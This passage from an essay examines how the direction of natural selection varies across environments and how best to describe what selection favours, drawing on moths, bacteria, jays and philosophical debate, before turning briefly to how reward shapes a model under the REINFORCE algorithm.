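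Short studies are especially hard to interpret. Kodama, Hard and Naish (2012), in *Temporal variation in selection on body length and date of return*, found that selection on coho salmon differed in direction between two groups of adults sampled a year apart, but two years are too few to distinguish a pattern from chance. The conclusion can also depend on the choice of statistics. *Spatially and temporally varying selection influence species boundaries in two sympatric Mimulus* compares monkeyflowers in 2013 and 2019. One of its analyses suggests that selection mostly kept its direction and became weaker in the wetter year, while another suggests that selection in meadow plants switched from favoring tall, early-flowering plants to favoring short, late-flowering ones.

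For some traits, the later evidence favours Morrissey and Hadfield. In birds and mammals, selection on the timing of events such as breeding tends to vary between years in strength but not in direction, according to work that *The magnitude of selection on growth varies among years* cites and agrees with. The meta-analysis *Adaptive responses of animals to climate change are most likely insufficient* finds that selection favoured earlier timing on average, with no significant trend over the years. For body measurements such as size, it finds no average direction. Selection on these traits may keep reversing, be weak, or push different species in different directions, and an average can't distinguish these possibilities.

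How often selection appears to reverse can depend on how success is measured, even within one population. *Natural and human‐induced environmental changes and their effects on adaptive potential* summarises ten years of work on tree swallows. Selection on laying date and clutch size fluctuated when the biologists measured success up to hatching, but they did not see this fluctuation at the nestling stage.

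Real fluctuations in selection can also add up to a steady pressure. *Integrating viability and fecundity selection to illuminate the adaptive nature* reports a three-year field study in which selection looked weak and variable when each year was taken alone, but strongly favored intermediate values when the years were combined. An extreme that did well in one season did badly in another, while intermediate values did tolerably in all of them. "Intermediate" would have been a lasting description of the favored trait, but one season's data would not have suggested it.

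### Fruit flies from spring to autumn

Fruit flies provide useful evidence because their pigmentation changes and reverses with the seasons each year, a pattern that sampling error should not produce. *Drosophila melanogaster pigmentation demonstrates adaptive phenotypic parallelism over multiple spatiotemporal scales* describes flies collected from an orchard in six successive years. Each year the females were less dark in autumn than in spring, and by the following spring the population was dark again. About 15 generations separate spring from autumn. The change was smaller in 2014 but in the same direction. Flies from colder latitudes are also darker, so temperature is a plausible cause, although Berardi, Beltz and colleagues (2026), in *Seasonal evolution of Drosophila melanogaster abdominal pigmentation*, link the seasonal change to a mixture of selective pressures.

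The flies' genes appear to go through similar cycles. At hundreds of sites in the genome, allele frequencies rise and fall by about 4–20% with the seasons, according to *Season-specific dominance broadly stabilizes polymorphism under symmetric and asymmetric multivoltinism*. The strength of the selection behind these changes is less clear. An allele that climbs from 50% to 54% in 15 generations needs an advantage of roughly 1% per generation, and one that climbs to 70% needs about 6%. The published selection coefficients that *Genetic Footprints of Seasonal Fluctuating Selection* uses for its simulations run from 0.01% to 1%, so they reach only the bottom of that range. The two sets of figures may refer to different sites or depend on different methods.

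The question is also unresolved in theory. Johnson, Tobler and colleagues (2026), in *Seasonal fluctuations in fitness result in severe reductions in effective population size*, observe that most models of fluctuating selection have been based on little data. In their simulations, seasonal selection greatly reduced the effective population size, which determines how much allele frequencies drift by chance. If that is right, a population that returns to the same colour every spring may still have lost genetic variation.

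### How long a trait description lasts

The cases with a clear direction give very different answers.

| Population | What selection favoured | How long the description held |
|---|---|---|
| Peppered moths in industrial England | Dark colour | About a century, or 100 generations |
| The same moths after the air improved | Light colour | Several decades, until few or no dark moths were left |
| Medium ground finches on Daphne Major | Large beaks | One drought; selection had reversed within a decade |
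| Fruit flies in an orchard | Less dark pigment | One warm season, or about 15 generations |
| Spittlebugs | Light colour | At least 47 years, with no reversal on record |

The data on spittlebugs, which are small sap-sucking insects, come from the same study that cites the 26 moth sites. Dark forms became less common between 1974 and 2021, probably because the climate was warming, and the selection coefficient against them was only about 0.01 to 0.02.

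The strength of selection is therefore a poor guide to how long its direction will last. Selection on the spittlebugs was weak and kept its direction for nearly half a century. Selection on the moths was several times stronger and kept its direction even longer, while selection on the finches was strong enough to change the population in a single drought and then reversed. In each case, the duration depended on how long the relevant part of the environment stayed the same. Factories kept the bark black for generations of moths, but the finches' conditions changed when the drought ended.

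## When selection alters its own conditions

Some traits change the conditions that favoured them just by becoming common. The soot that blackened the bark and the drought on Daphne Major arose independently of the moths' and finches' traits, but an individual's environment also includes the other members of its population. When a trait spreads, the environment therefore changes for all of them. Selection is frequency-dependent when a type's fitness depends on how common it and its rivals are.

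*Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target* takes two examples from Futuyma and Kirkpatrick's textbook *Evolution*, one about bushes that evolve into trees and the other about bacteria that poison one another.

### Bushes and trees

In a hypothetical population of bushes that put most of their energy into fruit, some evolve a trunk. A trunk takes energy to grow, but it lifts the leaves above the neighbouring bushes, which weaken and die in the shade and leave more water and nutrients for the tree. While trees are rare, this gain outweighs the energy spent on the trunk. Once trees are common, they mostly shade one another. They still have to put energy into their trunks, and there are hardly any bushes left to take light from.

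Selection can favour trunks throughout and still lower the average harvest. In an invented example, a bush among bushes bears 100 fruits a year, and a lone tree among bushes bears 120. Among trees, a bush bears 40 and a tree bears 70. Trees bear more than bushes in both settings, so they take over, and the average falls from 100 fruits to 70. If yields change in proportion to the share of trees nearby, every increase in that share lowers the average. When half the plants are trees, for example, trees bear 95 fruits, bushes bear 70, and the average is 82.5.

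This is consistent with Fisher's theorem, in which a change in the neighbours is a change in the environment. "Trunks" correctly describes the trait throughout, but "being taller than the neighbours" explains more because it shows why the benefit disappears when every plant has a trunk.

### Toxin and antidote

In the bacterial example, selection does change direction. Some bacteria make a toxin that kills their competitors and an antidote that protects them from it. Making either one takes energy. Suppose that in each round of growth, a cell that makes neither leaves 2.0 descendants on average, a cell that makes only the antidote leaves 1.8, and a producer, which makes both, leaves 1.5. Also suppose that if producers make up a given fraction of the cells in an area, the toxin kills that fraction of the unprotected cells there. Where half the cells are producers, half the unprotected cells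 die, and their average falls from 2.0 descendants to 1.0.

| Who is there at first | Who spreads | Descendants per cell | What selection favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unprotected cells, with producers making up half of a local clump | Producers | 1.5 against 1.0 | Having the toxin and the antidote |
| Producers | Cells with only the antidote | 1.8 against 1.5 | Losing the toxin |
| Cells with only the antidote | Unprotected cells | 2.0 against 1.8 | Losing the antidote |

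Once the unprotected cells have taken over, producers can invade again. Over the cycle, selection favours and later opposes both the toxin and the antidote, although nothing outside the population changes. Average growth falls from 2.0 to 1.5 when the producers take over, then rises to 1.8 and back to 2.0, so there is no net increase over a full cycle.

The stages differ greatly in speed. In the clump, producers go from 50% to 89% in three rounds. A mutant with only the antidote, starting at 1% among producers, takes about 25 rounds to reach half the population. An unprotected mutant, starting at 1% among cells with only the antidote, takes about 44 rounds to reach half.

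In a well-mixed population with these numbers, rare producers lose ground, contrary to Sotala's claim that making the toxin is advantageous as long as producers are rare. If 1% of the cells are producers, the toxin kills only 1% of the unprotected cells, which still leave an average of 1.98 descendants against the producers' 1.5. Producers gain ground only when they make up more than a quarter of the cells around them. A few producers growing in a clump can meet that condition even if they are very rare in the population as a whole.

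In a comment under the post, Sotala argued that reversals like this are not especially rare, since anything that uses energy, such as venom, fur or a liking for exercise, can become a burden. That burden makes a reversal possible, but a cycle also requires the trait's benefit to shrink as the trait spreads. Fur keeps an animal warm no matter how many of its neighbours have it, so selection normally turns against fur only when the climate changes.

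### Three strains of *E. coli*

In 2002 Benjamin Kerr and colleagues tested a similar cycle in the laboratory with three strains of the gut bacterium *E. coli*. One strain made both colicin, a toxin that kills other *E. coli*, and a protein that protected its own cells. Another was sensitive to the toxin.

The third strain had no antidote, but it was resistant. Resistance to colicin usually comes from mutations in the membrane proteins that the toxin uses to enter the cell. The cell also needs those proteins to take up nutrients, so resistance slows its growth.

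Kerr's team grew the strains against each other in pairs. Over a day in liquid, resistant cells doubled about 1.9 times as often as producers, but only 0.59 times as often as sensitive cells. The team did not measure producers against sensitive cells this way, but a drop of colicin on a layer of sensitive cells left a large clear patch. So producers killed sensitive cells, sensitive cells outgrew resistant ones, and resistant cells outgrew producers, as in rock–paper–scissors.

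The team then put all three strains together under three sets of conditions:

- In shaken flasks of liquid, the cells mixed freely.
- On static plates, the bacteria grew on a solid surface. Each day the team pressed the plate onto velvet and pressed a fresh plate onto the same velvet, which copied the pattern of patches.
- On mixed plates, the team pressed the old plate onto the velvet several times at different angles, which scrambled the pattern.

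On the static plates, all three strains were still abundant after a week, or about 66 generations. Photographs show patches of resistant cells advancing into patches of producers, which were advancing into patches of sensitive cells. In the flasks, the sensitive cells and the producers both fell below detectable levels, leaving only the resistant strain. The same happened on the mixed plates, so the outcome depended on mixing rather than on whether the cells grew in liquid or on a solid surface.

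A computer simulation by the same team suggests why. When cells interact with the whole population, the toxin reaches sensitive cells everywhere and wipes them out. The resistant cells then outgrow the producers, and the cycle stops because no sensitive cells are left to outgrow the resistant ones. When cells interact only with their immediate neighbours, each strain shrinks in some places while it spreads in others. The cycle in the textbook example can therefore repeat only if each displaced type survives somewhere or arises again by mutation.

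On a static plate, selection favoured the toxin at one boundary while opposing it at another. Someone who only counted cells across the whole plate would have found three strains persisting and might have concluded that selection was weak.

The experiment had only three replicates per treatment. Sensitive and resistant patches looked too similar for the team to see one advancing into the other, so they inferred the advance because sensitive cells did not steadily decline. They stopped after a week because the sensitive strain had produced many new resistant mutants, which their model did not allow for. The evidence that the three strains could coexist for much longer comes from the simulation. The Scientist's *Bacterial rock-paper-scissors* reports that Benjamin Kirkup and Margaret Riley later found signs of the same cycle in the intestines of mice, though other researchers were not convinced.

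### Jays and digital moths

How common a form is can also affect whether its camouflage works. A bird that has found several moths of one form may become better at spotting that form and overlook a rarer one. When predators take the common form in greater proportion than its share of the population, biologists call this apostatic selection.

We can add this effect to the invented sooty wood, where 60% of dark moths and 40% of light moths survive when the two are equally common. Suppose that each form's survival falls by three percentage points for every ten-point rise in its share of the population. When 90% of the moths are dark, 48% of the dark moths survive, compared with 52% of the light ones. Selection then favours light moths, even though the bark is still black and the birds still hunt by sight. The population settles at about 83% dark, where both forms survive at 50%. "Matching the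 bark" explains why most of the moths are dark, but light moths persist because each form survives better when it is rarer.

Average survival rises from 50% to about 52% and then falls back to 50%, so the average again doesn't show what selection has done.

Alan Bond and Alan Kamil studied apostatic selection by letting captive blue jays hunt for pictures of moths on computer screens. In an early version, the number of moths of each type that escaped determined how common that type was in the next round. This showed that apostatic selection could keep several types in the population. In *Visual Predators Select for Crypticity and Polymorphism in Virtual Prey* (2002), Bond and Kamil gave the moths artificial genes, with the effects of many genes adding up to set the brightness of each point on the wings. The moths could then evolve patterns that the experimenters had not drawn in advance,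 and the jays selected for both camouflage and variety.

*Spatial heterogeneity, predator cognition, and the evolution of color polymorphism* (Bond and Kamil, 2006) describes a later experiment that combined rarity with background matching. The jays searched for moths on backgrounds that mixed dark and light patches at three scales. When the patches were large, the moths evolved into two kinds, each specialised for one type of patch, but when the patches were small, they evolved into generalists. The direction of selection on a wing pattern therefore depended on the arrangement of the dark and light areas as well as their shade.

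The background also changed how the jays hunted. On complex backgrounds with many moth-like details, they searched slowly, one spot after another, and relied heavily on selective attention. This strengthened apostatic selection and produced more varied moths. On backgrounds with larger, more uniform patches, the jays could scan a whole patch quickly and concentrate on whichever type of patch was currently yielding the most moths. Apostatic selection was weaker there, and the moths varied less.

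These experiments show that real birds can produce both effects, but they can't show how strong either is in a wood, where moths also fly, choose where to rest and die of other causes.

### When selection maximises a fixed quantity

A trait can lose its advantage while selection steadily increases some other quantity. For the moths or the bacteria, we might look for a score that depends only on a type's own traits and that selection always increases. *When Does Evolution Optimise?* (Metz, Mylius and Diekmann, 2008) works out exactly when such a score exists.

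Fitness here is ρ(X, E), the long-run average growth rate that a type with traits X would have in environment E. A rare type can spread if its ρ is positive and dies out if it is negative. An established type has a ρ of zero, because in the long run it neither disappears nor grows without limit.

A score that selection maximises exists if and only if there is a number ψ(X) for each type and a number φ(E) for each environment such that:

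sign ρ(X, E) = sign [ψ(X) + φ(E)]

ψ measures how well a type copes, and φ measures how good the environment is. A type must increase when ψ + φ is positive and decrease when it is negative. The sum only has to match the sign of the growth rate, not its size, and only in environments that the types being studied can bring about when they are established.

The equation is restrictive because it puts all environments on a single scale from bad to good, so a change that makes life harder for one type can't make it easier for another. Kisdi and Geritz (2016) describe models of this kind as having a single variable through which the population affects its own growth, and growth always changes in the same direction as that variable. Metz and colleagues prove that environments can be put on a single scale if and only if types can be put on one where a higher score never hurts, so the condition can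 be stated for either the traits or the environment alone.

The definition also requires that selection maximise ψ whatever the limits on the available traits. Gyllenberg, Metz and Service (2011) point out in *When do optimisation arguments make evolutionary sense?* that without this requirement, one could always work out where evolution will end up and then choose a function that peaks there. Such a function would predict nothing, much as "surviving and reproducing" does not predict the colour of a moth.

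The two woods show how the condition can fail. Each surviving moth leaves two young, so in the sooty wood dark moths multiply by 1.2 in a generation and light moths by 0.8. Dark moths have a positive growth rate and light moths a negative one, which requires:

ψ(dark) + φ(sooty) > 0 > ψ(light) + φ(sooty)

Subtracting φ(sooty) from both sides gives ψ(dark) > ψ(light). In the clean wood, the growth rates are reversed, so the same steps give ψ(light) > ψ(dark). Both can't be true, so no fixed score of colour alone can be maximised in both woods. This holds for any choice of score, since the argument uses only the reversal in the ranking.

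The proof does not rule out a score for either wood on its own, or one that depends on both wing and bark. It also treats the two woods as separate environments. Because ρ is a long-run average, sooty and clean generations that alternated forever would count as one fluctuating environment. Each colour would then multiply by 1.2 × 0.8 = 0.96 every two generations, and neither would have an advantage.

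No score can fit the toxin cycle either. It would have to be higher for producers than for unprotected cells, higher for unprotected cells than for cells with only the antidote, and higher for cells with only the antidote than for producers. Gyllenberg and colleagues note that a single cycle of this kind proves that no score exists. Two types that can each spread when rare also prove it, since each would need a higher score than the other. The sooty wood with apostatic selection is such a case, even though its bark never changes.

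### Cases that meet the condition

The trees meet it, at least if trees and bushes are the only two types. Trees can spread among bushes but not the other way round, so any score that ranks trees higher will work. Selection here maximises the ability to win light from neighbours, and the average harvest falls as a result.

Metz and colleagues give the example of birds that compete for nest sites. Each spring, the sites go at random to birds that survived the winter, and the birds left without a site disappear. Suppose there are 100 sites, each breeding bird raises three young, and half of all birds, old and young, survive the winter. The population then settles at 200 birds each spring, and each has a one-in-two chance of getting a site.

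Now a mutant gathers more food and raises four young. Its numbers grow by 25% a year at first, because it does better whenever it gets a site, however crowded the wood is. By the time it has replaced the original type, there are 250 birds each spring, and the chance of getting a site has fallen to two in five. At that level of crowding, the mutant's numbers hold steady, while the original type's would shrink by 20% a year. Selection has maximised the ability to gather food and made nest sites as hard to get as possible.

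More generally, whenever selection maximises a score, it also minimises φ, the quality of the environment. The type that remains is the one that can just maintain its numbers in the worst conditions that any available type would create.

Other cases that meet the condition include:

- **One limiting resource.** If types compete for a single nutrient and the population reaches a steady state, the winner is the type that can survive on the lowest concentration of it. Experiments from 1976 and 1980 supported this prediction.
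- **Crowding that depends only on total numbers.** If the total population density is the only thing that holds growth back, selection maximises that density.
- **Deaths that strike at random.** If the population is limited only by an extra risk of death that is equal for every type and every stage of life, selection maximises the growth rate that a type would have without that risk. Gyllenberg and colleagues remark that textbooks usually leave out the requirement that the risk be equal.

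Metz and colleagues show that selection maximises a type's growth rate, or the number of young it produces in its lifetime, only in special cases, though textbooks often make the claim more generally. Selection maximises the growth rate only if a type that grows faster than another in one reference environment also grows faster in every other environment that matters. In the nest-site example, the mutant has the higher lifetime number of young in any given environment, but its spread worsens the environment until the number is back to one (counting half of each offspring for each parent). This answers an objection some authors raise, that selection seems to have nothing to maximise because the number must equal one in a stable population.

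These results apply most directly to organisms that reproduce without mating. In sexual species, they need the further assumption that inheritance does not prevent the best available type from becoming established.

It is harder to say how often real populations meet the condition. Gyllenberg and colleagues call such cases exceptions and say they are popular in textbooks because people like simple mathematics. Rohr and Loeuille (2022) likewise conclude from several works that evolution rarely optimises. Both judgements rest largely on theory, which can show how restrictive the condition is but not how many natural populations meet it.

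Biologists have still made many good predictions by assuming that organisms maximise something. According to Gyllenberg and colleagues, this works because a type that no rival can displace has the highest fitness in the environment it has helped to create. A biologist who measures that environment can therefore often predict which traits will be found in it. The method is much less useful for predicting the effects of a new fishing policy or a warmer climate, because the environment will also change, partly in response to the traits that spread.

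## Dark, camouflaged or fit: which description names the cause

On black bark, the dark moths are also the camouflaged moths and the ones most likely to survive. Counting the survivors can't show which of these descriptions explains the spread of dark moths, because all three apply to the same moths. We need to know which property helped them survive.

### Sober's sorting toy

Sober (2010), in *Natural Selection, Causality, and Laws*, describes a child's toy that contains balls and several discs with holes in them. The holes get smaller with each disc from top to bottom. The red balls are the largest, the yellow ones smaller and the green ones the smallest. If all the balls start at the top and someone shakes the toy, only the green ones reach the bottom.

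Elliott Sober, a philosopher of biology, first used the toy in 1984 to distinguish "selection of" from "selection for". Every ball at the bottom is both green and small, so there has been selection of green balls and of small balls. But a ball's colour has no effect on whether it fits through a hole, so there has been selection for smallness only.

Sober (2008), in *Fodor's Bubbe Meise Against Darwinism*, defines "selection for" and "selection of" a trait in living things. There is selection for a trait if having it causes organisms to survive and reproduce better. There is selection of a trait if the organisms that have it are fitter on average, for whatever reason.

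Imagining balls without the usual pairing of size and colour shows which property determines where a ball ends up. A large green ball would stay at the top, and a small red ball would fall to the bottom.

Birds evidently responded to how the wings looked in the experiment with artificial moths, which could not differ in hardiness. This counts against the possibility that the dark allele also made moths hardier and that dark wings spread as a by-product of hardiness. So does Kettlewell's finding that both forms lived about equally long in the laboratory.

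We have to change the bark and keep the wings the same to separate the effect of darkness from that of camouflage. A dark moth that flies from a sooty trunk to a pale one stays as dark but loses its advantage. Kettlewell's comparison of a sooty wood with a clean one comes close to this test, although the two woods differed in other ways. The shade of the bark was therefore as much a cause of survival as the shade of the wings, and "matching the bark" describes their combined effect.

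On black bark, darkening a light moth's wings would have helped it, so by Sober's definition there was still selection for dark colour in that population. Darkness was therefore not a mere by-product, as greenness is in the small balls. Similarly, the small balls in the toy fall because they are smaller than the holes, and Sober stresses that selection in nature also depends on such relations.

### Fodor's objection

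The philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Massimo Piattelli-Palmarini attacked Sober's distinction in their 2010 book *What Darwin Got Wrong*. One of their examples is the heart, which pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise. Biologists would say that there was selection for pumping blood and not for the noise. As Sober reconstructs it, the argument against saying so has four premises:

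1. If there was selection for pumping and not for the noise, then some claims about what would have happened must be true, such as that silent hearts would also have spread.
2. Those claims can be true only if selection has a mind that chooses between traits, or if there are laws about which traits selection favours.
3. Selection has no mind.
4. There are no such laws, because whether a trait helps depends too much on the context.

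It would follow that when two traits always occur together, there can't be selection for one and not the other.

Sober accepted the first and third premises. Against the fourth, he pointed out that there are laws of gravity even though the gravitational force on the Earth depends on the mass of the Sun, the Moon and everything else. The laws just need many placeholders. Fodor had observed that being big is not in general better than being small. Sober replied in 2008 that such comparisons leave out the environment, including predators, diseases and the other traits in the population. "Dark moths do better than light ones" leaves it out too. Once we add black bark and birds that hunt by sight, we have reason to prefer that statement to its opposite.

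His example of a law that does include the environment is Fisher's model of the sex ratio. Suppose 200 males and 100 females produce 600 young. Each has one father and one mother, so males average three young and females six. A parent who raises daughters can then expect more grandchildren than one who raises the same number of sons. If mating is random and sons and daughters take the same resources to raise, there will be selection for producing daughters whenever males are in the majority. The description "selection for producing the rarer sex" remains true even after daughters become common and there is no longer selection for producing them.

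Sober also doubted the second premise. Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini accepted that mud could have caused Napoleon to lose the Battle of Waterloo even if there are no laws about mud. Likewise, a claim about what caused moths to survive in one wood might be true without a law about selection.

They also accepted that scientists can separate causes from correlations in other fields. Someone who gets tipsy on whisky with ice can find the cause by trying whisky without ice, and then iced water. Sober replied that biologists can do the same with hearts or genes, for example by disabling first one and then the other of two genes that always occur together. Selection has no mind, unlike the biologists, but the causal fact they discover doesn't depend on anyone's choosing. I think this reply succeeds, because "selection for" is only a claim about causes. In a recorded discussion with Sober in 2010,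 Fodor denied that the book rules out such facts and said its thesis was that there can be no theory of them.

They also objected that what the toy selects for depends on what its user wants. Someone sifting flour wants what falls through, but someone panning for gold wants what stays behind. Sober answered that he had stipulated reaching the bottom as the aim, and that either way the toy sorts by size and not by colour. In nature nobody has to stipulate an aim, because there is selection for traits that enhance survival and reproduction.

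Luque (2016), in *From Toys to Games*, cites a version of the toy by Diéguez with a built-in direction. One machine destroys the balls that remain above, and another copies the ones at the bottom. Small green balls then multiply regardless of what anyone wants. In this version, being copied is the measure of success, and smallness causes it. For moths, the measure of success is survival and reproduction, and the cause is colour or camouflage.

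### Descriptions that need not compete

Darkness and camouflage both helped the moths survive, so neither is a mere side effect like the noise of the heart. In 1995 the philosophers Goode and Griffiths argued that the counterfactual test doesn't apply to some pairs of properties. *On Several Misuses of Sober's Selection for/Selection of Distinction* (Artiga 2011) recounts their example, the polar bear's coat.

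A thick coat is both warm and heavy. A heavy coat that wasn't warm would not have spread, but a warm coat that wasn't heavy would have, so there was selection for warmth. But the same reasoning also implies that there was selection for enhancing fitness and none for warmth, because a warm coat that didn't enhance fitness would not have spread, while a coat that enhanced fitness in some other way would have. The argument would work equally well for any trait, so it implies that nothing evolves because of selection for warmth, speed or camouflage.

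Goode and Griffiths thought this conclusion absurd. In their view, warmth and fitness belong to different levels of explanation. The coat enhanced fitness by being warm, so the two descriptions supplement each other. For the moths, this would mean that dark wings helped them survive by matching the bark, and we wouldn't have to choose among the three descriptions.

Artiga agreed that the test fails for some pairs, such as "red" and "coloured". A ball can't be red without being coloured, so we can't imagine the first without the second. But a coat can be warm without enhancing fitness, for example in a hot climate. Warmth and fitness therefore aren't related as red and coloured are, so Goode and Griffiths' reason for exempting them from the test fails. Wings can also be dark without providing camouflage, as they were when the bark turned pale.

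Artiga explained the problem differently. Sober's test changes one possible cause while holding the environment and the outcome fixed. It can separate a cause from something that merely accompanies it, but it can't single out one property when several are causes. Artiga's example is a frog that snaps at small, dark, moving things, which are usually flies. Philosophers have used the test to decide whether the frog's brain represents a dark dot, a fly or food. But every candidate made a difference, because if flies had not been dark, or had not been nutritious, the frogs would have died out or evolved a different way of detecting prey.

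He also objected to settling the question by asking what frogs would have evolved if flies had lacked some protein. The answer would depend on whether other animals with that protein were easy to catch, which seems irrelevant to what frogs represent now. Similarly, how the moths would have evolved on red bark depends partly on whether a red mutation would have occurred, which has no bearing on why dark moths spread in Manchester.

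Artiga's criticism defeats Goode and Griffiths' argument but leaves their conclusion about cases like the moths largely intact. If darkness and camouflage both caused survival, both descriptions of the cause are true. The argument that selection is only ever for fitness fails on either account.

### Whether there can be selection for fitness

It is harder to say whether fitness is a cause at all. Luque explains that in 1984 Sober compared an organism's overall fitness to life expectancy. Life expectancy summarises the factors that affect how long a person will live, such as smoking and heart disease, but isn't itself one of them. Overall fitness summarises an organism's traits in the same way, so on this view there is selection for particular traits but not for overall fitness. Sober later argued that variation in fitness can cause a population to evolve. Luque accepts this but adds that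 we can't tell from it which trait was responsible.

A summary can also hide selection altogether. Jeler, in *Trait-centered vs. fitness-centered definitions of natural selection*, discusses a case of Sober's in which one type of organism is more vulnerable to disease and another to predators. With invented numbers, suppose there are 100 of each type. Disease kills 30 of the first type and 10 of the second, and predators kill 10 of the first and 30 of the second. Sixty of each type survive, so their fitness is equal. Anyone who defines selection as a difference in fitness has to say that there was none, although there was selection for resisting disease and for resisting predators.

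Something similar happens in the water boatman *Sigara falleni*, an insect that Candolin studied in the laboratory in 2004. Males try to stop one another from mounting females. A large body helps in these contests, while a large claw-like segment on the front legs is a handicap. Large males tend to have large segments, so segment size made no net difference to mating success. Jeler concludes that we should define selection by the effects of traits, not by differences in fitness.

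Jeler's next case is also a problem for Sober's definition. Females of the same species prefer males with large segments, so the same trait can help a male in courtship and harm him in contests. If the two effects cancelled exactly, large segments would not improve a male's overall success, and Sober's definition would seem to imply that there was no selection for them. He solves this by counting a trait as a cause if it contributes to success through at least one route, even if it reduces it through another.

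### The breeder and the birds

The commenter who objected to Sotala's breeder example under *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target* agreed that fitness "is not a single stationary thing" and that calling it evolution's objective is sloppy shorthand. They disputed Sotala's description of traits as chosen at random, writing that traits are "not drawn from a hat". That description would be apt if moths became lighter or darker for reasons unrelated to survival, but in both periods the colour that spread was the one that survived better.

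The commenter treated the breeder as a different causal case because a breeder can choose the colour first, whereas in the wild the environment determines which colour is favoured. The commenter agreed that colour is the more natural description of the breeder's goal.

We can test this by blackening the bark in both places. The breeder goes on choosing light moths, but in the wood dark moths gain the advantage over light ones. So "light colour" still correctly describes what the breeder favours, but no longer describes what the birds' hunting favours. The equations take the rates of survival or breeding as given and don't include how those rates would change if the bark did, so Sotala could not infer from the shared equations that the two processes have the same kind of target.

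The commenter's contrast needs adjusting, because the breeder is part of the moths' environment. When the breeder's taste changes, the environment again changes first and the favoured colour follows. The two cases differ instead in that the breeder's choice depends only on the wing, whereas the birds' success depends on the wing and the bark together.

The objection also gives no reason to prefer survival to camouflage as the constant target. The commenter's account of the moths still works if we replace "surviving" with "matching the bark".

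The commenter supported their view with a comparison to AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. Training may reward a tactic only until opponents learn to defend against it, but the aim is still to win. Sotala replied that his toxin-making bacteria were more like a program whose training rewarded it first for winning and then for losing. The commenter answered that having many offspring is as constant a feature of evolutionary success as holding more territory is of success in Go.

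I think the commenter is right that offspring give the fitness description some content, since we can count them without knowing anything about wings. But knowing that selection favours leaving more offspring doesn't tell us which colour will spread unless we also know what the wood looks like.

Biologists are similarly divided over which question to ask. Fromhage, Jennions and colleagues write in *Fitness as the organismal performance measure guiding adaptive evolution* that concepts such as fitness were meant to explain in what sense, if any, selection cumulatively improves the design of organisms. Others have tried to replace that problem with more tractable questions, such as whether selection favours a given trait.

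### Predictions for a third environment

The descriptions were made to fit black bark and pale bark, so a fairer test is what someone could predict from those descriptions in an environment new to the moths.

| New environment | Prediction from "dark colour" | Prediction from "matching the bark" | Prediction from "surviving and reproducing" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddish bark, birds that hunt by sight | Dark moths spread | Whichever form looks more like the bark to a bird spreads | Whichever form does better spreads |
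| Black bark, predators that hunt by smell | Dark moths spread | Dark moths spread | Whichever form does better spreads |
| Black bark, a breeder who likes light moths and no birds | Dark moths spread | Dark moths spread | Whichever form does better spreads |

On reddish bark, the prediction from "dark colour" could come true only by luck. With the relational description, "camouflaged", we can measure how closely each form matches the bark. In the bird-vision study, the dark moths matched plain bark better than the pale moths did, but only in lightness. If both forms differ from the red bark's colour by about the same amount, the form closer in lightness should spread. If a rust-coloured mutant appeared, it should do better than either, which "dark colour" gives us no reason to expect. We can't predict from either description whether such a mutant will appear.

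"Matching the bark" also fails to name the cause when predators hunt by smell. The nearest real evidence comes from the bats in Majerus's experiment, which find their prey by echo and ate the two forms in almost equal numbers. If dark pigment had a stronger scent, predators that hunt by smell would make dark moths rarer on black bark, even though dark moths are best camouflaged there. The breeder in the last row would have the same effect by choosing light moths.

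We could repair the relational description by widening it to "being hard for predators to find", which covers scent as well as colour, and also birds that overlook rare forms. But this would fail in an epidemic that killed moths regardless of how well they hid. "Surviving" would cover the epidemic, but not a case where females' choice of mates decided which moths left young. "Surviving and reproducing" has no such exceptions.

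Each of these changes makes the description hold in more environments, but we then need to know more to predict a colour. "Dark colour" was enough for Manchester between 1848 and 1895, but "matching the bark" is better for a wood where the soot may clear and the birds will stay.

A broad description can still be useful in science. Sober argued this against Fodor using Fodor's own earlier point that a general property can appear in laws even when many different physical features can produce it. For example, a moth could be hard to find because it has dark wings on soot, pale wings on lichen, or a faint scent among predators that hunt by smell.

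The fitness description is the limiting case. *Fitness as a function* treats reproductive success as the result of an organism's capacities together with its environment, and the result alone doesn't show what contributed to it. Sober's distinction between source laws and consequence laws helps explain why the fitness description is still so widely used. Source laws describe the circumstances that give rise to selection, such as birds hunting by sight against black bark. Consequence laws describe what happens once organisms differ in fitness, whatever produced the differences. Sober compares this to physics, where gravity and electricity have separate source laws, but F = ma gives the acceleration that either force produces.

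Given the survival rates in the invented sooty wood, the share of dark moths rises by the same amount whether the cause is birds, a breeder or a disease that affects light moths. Someone who knew only those rates could predict next year's share if conditions stayed the same, but not which form would do better if the bark turned red.

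## What reward does to a model during training

In reinforcement learning, a program scores a model's actions and changes the model's weights based on the scores. As with the moths' survival rates, the formula includes the score but not the reason for it.

### A single update

Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, introduced a family of such formulas under the name REINFORCE. In today's usual notation, each action changes the weights by:

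Δθ = α (G − b) ∇ ln π(A | S)

Here θ is the full set of weights, S is the situation, and π is the policy. The training program draws one action, A, at random according to the policy's probabilities, and only that action enters the formula. Even if another action would have earned ten times the reward, that reward doesn't affect the weights until the program draws that action.

The gradient, ∇ ln π(A | S), is a list with one number for each weight. Each number is the rate at which the logarithm of A's probability changes as that weight increases. Adding a small multiple of this list to the weights makes A more likely the next time S occurs. The logarithm corrects for how often each action comes up. Its gradient is the gradient of the probability divided by the probability, so common actions, which come up more often, get a smaller push each time.

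The return, G, is the total reward from that action to the end of the episode, and it multiplies the whole list. A return of 2 moves the weights in the same direction as a return of 1, but twice as far, and a negative return moves them in the opposite direction. The step size, α, is usually a small constant the developer chooses. The baseline, b, is a number the program subtracts from the return, and for now it can be zero.

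Sometimes a model gets one score for a whole episode, as when a grader, an automated process that scores a model's output, marks a chatbot's complete answer. Williams's version for this case adds up the gradients of every action in the episode and multiplies the sum by the score. A correct answer with a cheerful opening therefore makes both the reasoning and the opening more likely. If cheerful openings are equally common in right and wrong answers, these effects cancel out over many episodes. But if the same weights produce both the reasoning and the cheerfulness, cheerful openings will become more common even though they never affected a score, which Sober would call selection of cheerfulness but not selection for it.

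A commenter on *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target* used the REINFORCE formula to extend Sotala's argument to AI: "reward is a measure of update strength, not the selection target". The commenter noted that reward multiplies the step size, while the actions the model took determine the step's direction. They added that the multiplier is strictly the return, and that newer algorithms can be more complicated.

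### The two woods as two actions

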